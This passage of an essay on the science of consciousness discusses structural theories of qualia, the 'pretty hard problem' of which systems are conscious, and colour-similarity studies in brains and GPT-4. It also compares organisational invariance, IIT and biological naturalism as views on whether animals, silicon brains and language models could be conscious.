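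The remark comes from a conversation with Musser, who was surprised that Loorits no longer favored his earlier idea. Closer to Truth cites Musser's writing for it, including the 2023 book *Putting Ourselves Back in the Equation*, rather than a paper by Loorits. It also says Loorits thinks that qualities elude scientific description as long as they feel intrinsic. But Musser gives nearly the same sentence as his own opinion in the Nautilus article he adapted from the book. The article presents the overtone idea as promising and doesn't mention that Loorits had changed his mind.

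The concession is therefore brief and second-hand, and Loorits did not withdraw the claim that qualities are relational. Still, the 2014 argument does have a real gap. The hypothesis about thresholds explains why a person can't list the components of red, but not why their combined effect on her feels like anything. In *The hidden structure of consciousness*, Forti (2024) takes up Loorits's demand for a structural analysis of qualities, but judges that three decades of research do not seem to have bridged the explanatory gap.

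In *Qualities and Consciousness*, David Rosenthal argues that mental qualities are mysterious only if we assume they are conscious by nature, because then we could learn what they are only through consciousness. If qualities can also occur unconsciously, as he believes, researchers can study them through their causes and effects. The redness of red would then be an ordinary scientific topic, but he would still need his separate theory of what makes a quality conscious to address the rest of the hard problem.

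### Is "consciousness" the right concept?

The hard problem might also disappear if scientists stop using the concept of consciousness. In *What if ‘consciousness’ isn’t real?*, Bayne (2026) suggests that "consciousness" may not belong in the language of science. A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature, and "consciousness" might group things that don't belong together or separate things that do.

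Bayne draws on a 1988 paper in which the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". In Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile, the word *rakizuam* covers part of what "consciousness" means but also includes an awareness of depending on other people and on nature. Bayne accepts that the lack of a word proves nothing by itself, since those languages have no word for quarks either. He takes it to show only that people can think about minds without putting consciousness at the centre.

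If the concept of consciousness did break up, questions about consciousness in general might need rewording. The hard problem would be more difficult to remove this way, because someone can ask why tasting a strawberry feels like anything without assuming that the taste has the same nature as every other experience.

### What would count as dissolution?

A fall in the number of people who believe in the hard problem would be poor evidence that it had dissolved, because the number could drop due to fashion. The number could also stay high even if illusionists are right, since some illusions persist after they are explained. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after we have measured them.

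A better sign that the hard problem is disappearing would be an argument that starts from premises a believer in special qualities accepts and concludes that functions or structures are all there is to explain. Dennett's subtraction was an attempt at one. A proof that no structural description could entail any fact about experience would count heavily against the idea that explaining structure could dissolve the problem. The structure-and-dynamics argument is still too disputed to be that proof.

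Experiments on the meta-problem could provide relevant evidence. If researchers found a mechanism that predicted which experiences people would call simple and indescribable, and could change those judgements by altering it, that would support the idea that qualities seem simple because their structure is hidden. If people who became aware of the components of red also said that they now understood why it looks as it does, as listeners do with the guitar note, the explanatory gap for that quality would have narrowed for them. If they noticed the components and found red as baffling as before, that would count against Loorits's original proposal, although he could say that the device had revealed too few of them. Either result would leave open why experience accompanies the network at all, unless illusionists can establish that nothing beyond the judgements needs explaining.

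## Can a structural theory say which beings are conscious?

Nobody doubts that the participants in the 93-colour study saw colours, so the researchers could assume this and study only how the colours were related. But people disagree about whether a bee or a computer program experiences anything. If structural theorists must assume that a being has experiences, then by setting aside the question of why experience exists, they may also have given up on finding out which beings have it.

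The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls a theory of consciousness "universal" if it covers all animals, all possible AI systems and all possible forms of alien life. In *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness* (2025), he argues that we are not at all close to having one. One reason is that we know about our own consciousness by introspection, and we can't use introspection to find out whether a bee is conscious.

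### The pretty hard problem

The question of which physical systems are conscious is usually called the "pretty-hard problem", a name the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave it in 2014. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he doubted that any scientific theory could explain why consciousness exists, because zombies would always be conceivable. He knew of no such argument against working out which systems are conscious.

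Aaronson thought a good answer had to agree with common sense wherever common sense has a clear view. It should imply that most humans are conscious, that dogs and horses are conscious to a lesser degree, and that rocks, livers, colonies of bacteria and the digital computers of the time are not conscious, or barely so. It should also imply that a room full of people has no consciousness of its own on top of theirs. He thought only a theory that passed these tests could be trusted on octopuses, fetuses or AI. In a 2019 talk, he said the clear cases matter so much because we have no independent "consciousness-meter" with which to check a theory's predictions.

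Chalmers liked the problem and refined it in a comment on Aaronson's post. He pointed out that a theory could match our intuitions about which systems are conscious and still be wrong, and that scientists should want the correct theory. He also thought a complete theory would distinguish between kinds of experience, since one creature might have only visual experiences and another only auditory ones. His version of the problem is to find a theory that specifies which states of consciousness, if any, are associated with any given physical system.

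Structural theories are much better suited to describing a creature's experiences than to showing that it has any. A structural theorist might work out that a creature's colour experiences have two dimensions, or that two smells seem alike to it. But as Chalmers said of the structural strategy in 1995, this establishes only how the experiences would be related if the creature had any. To conclude that the creature is conscious, the theorist would need to know that everything with the relevant structure has experience.

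### The same structure in unconscious perception

Experiments on people can test whether similarity structure is a sign of experience, because people can respond to things they say they did not see. If unseen pictures evoke brain activity with the same similarity structure as seen ones, the structure is not a reliable sign of experience. *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness* points out that Rosenthal's quality spaces cannot define what is distinctive about conscious qualities, because they also allow for unconscious ones.

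Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, looked for such a structure in fMRI scans of seven people who each completed 1,728 trials. On each trial, one of 96 greyscale images of animate or inanimate things appeared briefly, with visual noise before and after it. Participants judged whether the thing was animate and then rated how clearly they had seen it. The images lasted an average of 25 milliseconds when participants reported no experience and 47 milliseconds when they reported a clear one.

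Mei and Soto described each image by the features that ResNet50, an artificial neural network for recognising objects, extracts from it. They built a model to predict brain activity from these features, using one person's responses to seen images. They used the model to predict another person's responses to unseen images, and compared the predicted similarities among the 96 images with the actual ones. The two matched better than chance in visual areas and in parts of the parietal and frontal cortex. The result held when they analysed only the four participants who had been guessing whether unseen things were animate.

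So some similarity structure carries over from conscious to unconscious vision, but perhaps not much. Mei and Soto plotted the correlations for both seen and unseen images on a scale from 0 to 0.03. Correlations this small cannot show that the two structures are the same. They were also correlations with a computer's description of the images, not with how similar the images looked to anyone.

Other findings suggest that conscious and unconscious processing differ in structure. According to *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex*, V1 responds similarly to the orientation of masked and visible stimuli, but the fine-grained patterns in higher visual areas differ between the two. This is roughly what structuralists would hope for, since they prefer V4 to V1 as the basis of colour experience.

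It is also hard to be sure that a stimulus was unseen, because someone who glimpsed a picture faintly may be cautious and say that she saw nothing. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) used slightly misaligned lines and measured visibility in a way that avoids this bias. They found some signs of perception without awareness but no conclusive evidence. Some cases also provide no unconscious structure to examine. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* describes a patient, SL, who had to say whether stimuli in her blind field were red or green. When she reported no experience of highly discriminable stimuli, she was right 50.16 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

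### Language models and the colour circle

The best-known example of a human-like structure outside the brain comes from language models. The 93-colour study also compared people's ratings with those of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An earlier comparison used correlations for only 23 colours, but this one used all 93 and aligned the ratings without labels.

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* reports that GPT-4's colour structure aligned "remarkably well" with that of people with typical colour vision, and that GPT-3.5's aligned less well.

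The colour ratings of colour-blind groups hardly aligned with those of typical groups. If alignment with typical human ratings were a test for colour experience, GPT-4 would do far better on it than colour-blind people, who do see colours. So the test doesn't measure whether anyone is having an experience.

GPT-4's success can also be explained by its training on human writing, in which people call orange reddish and place turquoise between green and blue. A model that learns these patterns can reproduce the structure of human colour experience without having experiences of its own, as a printed table of the ratings does. GPT-4's ratings are therefore poor evidence either way, because we would expect them whether or not it had experiences. A bee's choices among coloured flowers are better evidence in this respect, because bees do not learn from human descriptions of colour.

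A structuralist can reply that neurophenomenal structuralism concerns the similarity of patterns of activity inside a system, not the similarity of ratings, and that a model could give human-like answers without human-like patterns behind them. This is fair, but the researcher would then have to know which patterns inside a computer to examine. In people, she chooses among brain areas by comparing their activity with experiences she already knows people have, and she has no such knowledge about a computer.

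### Can structuralism be general?

Fink and Kob (2024) ask this question in the title of their book chapter, *Can structuralist theories be general theories of consciousness?* According to Kob (2023), the answer depends on whether the neural structures that match experience occur only when people are conscious of something or also when they are not.

On what Kob calls a local view, a sensory area works differently when its contents become conscious. For example, signals might begin to circulate within the area instead of only passing through. This would probably change which neurons fire together, and so change the similarities between patterns of activity. A particular structure could then serve as a sign of conscious processing. On a non-local view, sensory areas have much the same structure whether or not their contents are conscious, and a state becomes conscious only when a further process,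 such as global broadcasting, acts on it. Structure would then help researchers find candidate areas but not tell conscious from unconscious processing.

Kob finds it more plausible that distinctive structures appear with consciousness. He points to blindsight, where patients may do well on one task but have a very different pattern of performance from other people across many tasks. He admits that there is little direct evidence, because unseen stimuli produce such weak signals. A distinctive structure also wouldn't prove the local view right. Attention can reshape activity in sensory areas, and broadcasting might do the same, in which case the structure would result from the process that makes a state conscious. Kob concludes that such structures may be necessary for experience but not sufficient.

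Even the result he hopes for would be a discovery about people. Suppose a certain structure appeared in human V4 when, and only when, someone saw a colour. Researchers who found it in a crow would have some reason to think crows see colours consciously, since crows are our distant relatives and face similar problems. If they found it in a computer chip, they would have to decide whether the structure matters by itself or only in a living brain. Further human experiments could not settle this, because all human participants have living brains.

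*How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* recommends tests of what an experience is like, partly because they avoid the difficulties of other tests for consciousness. Theorists who want to know whether a system is conscious at all need a further assumption to generalize from humans to other beings. Three such assumptions have been especially influential, and they lead to very different conclusions.

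### Organisational invariance

Chalmers thinks a system's conscious experience depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. His principle of organisational invariance is that two systems with the same organisation, described in enough detail to determine their behaviour, have exactly the same kinds of experience. On this principle, a neuron-for-neuron silicon copy of a person's brain would have the same experience of red as that person.

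He claims this only as a law of nature. He accepts that a silicon copy without experience is conceivable, as zombies are, but argues that none could exist in our world. His main argument begins by supposing that one could.

1. Suppose that Anna's silicon copy has the same organisation as Anna but sees blue where she sees red.
2. Imagine a series of brains between the two, with chips replacing a further tenth of the neurons each time. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from one to the other. Somewhere in the series, two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences.
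3. Those two brains differ only in one circuit, which consists of neurons in one and chips in the other. To keep the example simple, let the first be Anna's own brain.
4. A surgeon installs the silicon circuit in Anna's head as a backup, with a switch that puts either circuit in control.
5. Anna looks at an apple while the surgeon flips the switch back and forth. Her experience changes from red to blue and back again. Chalmers calls these "dancing qualia".
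6. The two circuits do the same job, so everything else in her brain carries on as it would have done anyway. She doesn't start, exclaim or form the judgement that anything has changed.
7. It is hard to believe that a rational person who was paying attention could fail to notice such a change. So the original supposition is probably false.

Chalmers admits that the argument has some small gaps. It doesn't rule out differences in experience that are too slight to notice, or that occur at the edge of the visual field, where Anna isn't attending. It also doesn't rule out that a much faster or slower copy would have different experiences, because a surgeon could not swap circuits that run at different speeds. None of these gaps seems promising for an opponent.

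The weakest premise, in the last step, is that people can notice large changes in their experience. If noticing consists in what Anna judges and says, the set-up implies that she notices nothing, and the only question is whether this is absurd. An opponent who thinks that experience depends partly on the material has already accepted that experience can vary while judgement stays the same. The opponent could add that Anna's memory depends on the same altered brain. When Anna recalls how the apple looked a second ago, she may now recall it as blue, and so find no difference. In Shoemaker's story of the overnight inversion, Anna noticed the change only because her memory had not changed.

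*Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) goes further, claiming that the argument has a gap nobody can close. Chalmers never presented it as a proof. He replies that if we give up the premise, we lose our reason for thinking that our own experiences are stable. The molecules in our neurons change all the time, and our experiences of colour might be changing now without our noticing. This is a real problem, but an opponent could limit it by holding that only large differences in material affect experience, such as the difference between living cells and silicon.

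A companion argument supposes that the copy has no experience at all. Halfway through the replacement, a person would then presumably have faded experiences, seeing dull pink while sincerely describing bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a perfectly rational person could be so wrong about everything she experiences. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen replies partly by appealing to vagueness, since there may be no sharp line between being conscious and not being conscious.

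Even if we accept organisational invariance, we learn very little about which actual animals and machines are conscious. The principle covers only systems with exactly the same organisation, and neither a bat's brain nor a language model has the same organisation as a human brain. Chalmers acknowledged that the principle leaves open what sort of organisation gives rise to experience.

### Physical integration

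IIT's supporters reject Chalmers's principle, at least as it applies to computers. Tononi and Koch argue in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* that even a complete computer simulation of a human brain, down to the synapses, would not be conscious, just as a simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. IIT applies to the computer itself rather than to the simulation. Each of the computer's circuit elements connects directly to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break down into many tiny systems with hardly any integrated information.

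*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that this is true whatever the software, even if it simulates a brain flawlessly, and that functionalism about consciousness must therefore be false if IIT is true. But IIT doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain whose parts physically affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as we are. A supporter of IIT could therefore agree with Chalmers about some silicon copies of Anna, but not about a copy that existed only as a program on an ordinary computer.

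IIT also implies that some very simple devices are conscious, and Aaronson rejected it for this reason. He considered the codes that protect data on DVDs from scratches. To store the numbers 3 and 2, a machine might calculate 3 + 2*x* for *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and record the results: 5, 7, 9 and 11. Any two of these are enough to recover the original pair. The code works because every result depends on both numbers, and in a large version every group of outputs depends heavily on every group of inputs. Φ, in the definition Aaronson used, was meant to measure this kind of dependence. He calculated that a big enough system of this kind would have a higher Φ than any plausible estimate for the human brain, although it only multiplies and adds.

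Aaronson argued that other codes give a similarly high Φ even when each part connects to only a few others, as in real circuits. Tononi responded with a rebuttal, which Aaronson published with *Giulio Tononi and Me*. He was prepared to accept that a large, simple grid could be conscious and to reject the intuition that it could not. Chalmers thought Tononi could reply this way if he had something better than intuition to rely on, such as evidence from introspection or the simplicity of his principles.

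Common sense is weak evidence about whether a grid is conscious, since nobody has ever had reason to form reliable opinions about grids. But the evidence for IIT comes from human brains, where integration occurs together with life, behaviour and much else, so it doesn't show that integration alone is enough for consciousness.

### Life

On a third view, experience depends on biology. John Searle, an early defender, imagined what it might be like to have one's neurons gradually replaced with chips. A patient finds that she is going blind and tries to say so, but hears her own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers objected that nothing in the patient's brain could account for this new, horrified belief, because the chips do exactly what the neurons did and the remaining neurons fire as they would have without the replacement.

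Anil Seth defends a more cautious version in his work on biological naturalism. He argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone is unlikely to be enough. This fits his account of the self, which he bases on how the body is regulated. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but would be more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

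Seth's view and organisational invariance are less opposed than they look. Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle could hold even if every conscious system were made of neurons or similar cells, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the required organisation. If part of what a neuron does depends on its metabolism, a chip that did all the same things might have to be very like a living cell.

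Being alive is not enough for consciousness, or bacteria would be conscious. A biological theorist, who assumes that only living things can be conscious, still has to say which of them are. Her assumption is more useful for ruling out computers than for deciding whether bees are conscious.

| | Organisational invariance | IIT | Seth's biological view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A bat** | Nothing follows | Conscious if its brain is integrated enough, but nobody can calculate how much | Meets the condition of being alive, which may not be enough |
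| **A silicon copy of a human brain** | Conscious, with the same experiences | Conscious if its parts physically interact as neurons do | Doubtful, unless it is also much like a living thing |
| **A brain simulated on an ordinary computer** | Conscious, if the simulation has the same organisation | Not conscious as a whole | Unlikely to be conscious |
| **A language model on an ordinary computer** | Nothing follows | Not conscious as a whole | Unlikely to be conscious |

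### What structure contributes

Honeybees have three kinds of colour receptor, one of them sensitive to ultraviolet. Researchers can work out which colours bees treat as similar by training them to visit one colour and watching which others they mistake for it. A structural theorist could use the results to predict how a bee's colour experiences are related, including experiences involving ultraviolet that no human has. Supporters of all three assumptions could accept the prediction, provided that bees have experiences and that the structure of those experiences matches what bees can tell apart, but none of them could use it to show that bees have experiences.

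Their disagreement about computers also rests on grounds other than structural evidence. Chalmers relies on what a person could fail to notice, and Seth on the connection between brains and the regulation of living bodies. Two people could agree on every similarity rating and brain scan and still disagree about whether a simulated brain sees colours. IIT is a partial exception, because the same cause–effect structure is supposed to settle both whether a system is conscious and what its experience is like. But similarity ratings and the accounts of space and time bear only on what experience is like. IIT's supporters exclude ordinary computers by appealing to the integration and exclusion postulates, which would need separate support.

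The answer matters for how we should treat other beings. A solution to the pretty hard problem would not reduce the debates about abortion, animal rights and AI to calculation, as Aaronson joked it would, because people who agreed about which beings are conscious could still disagree about what they owe them. Mogensen notes that conscious digital minds could have enormous moral importance, because they might be capable of far greater well-being and suffering than humans. If a machine had states related to one another as human pains are, a structural theory might help us judge which of them would be worst, but whether any of them hurt would depend on which of the three assumptions was right.
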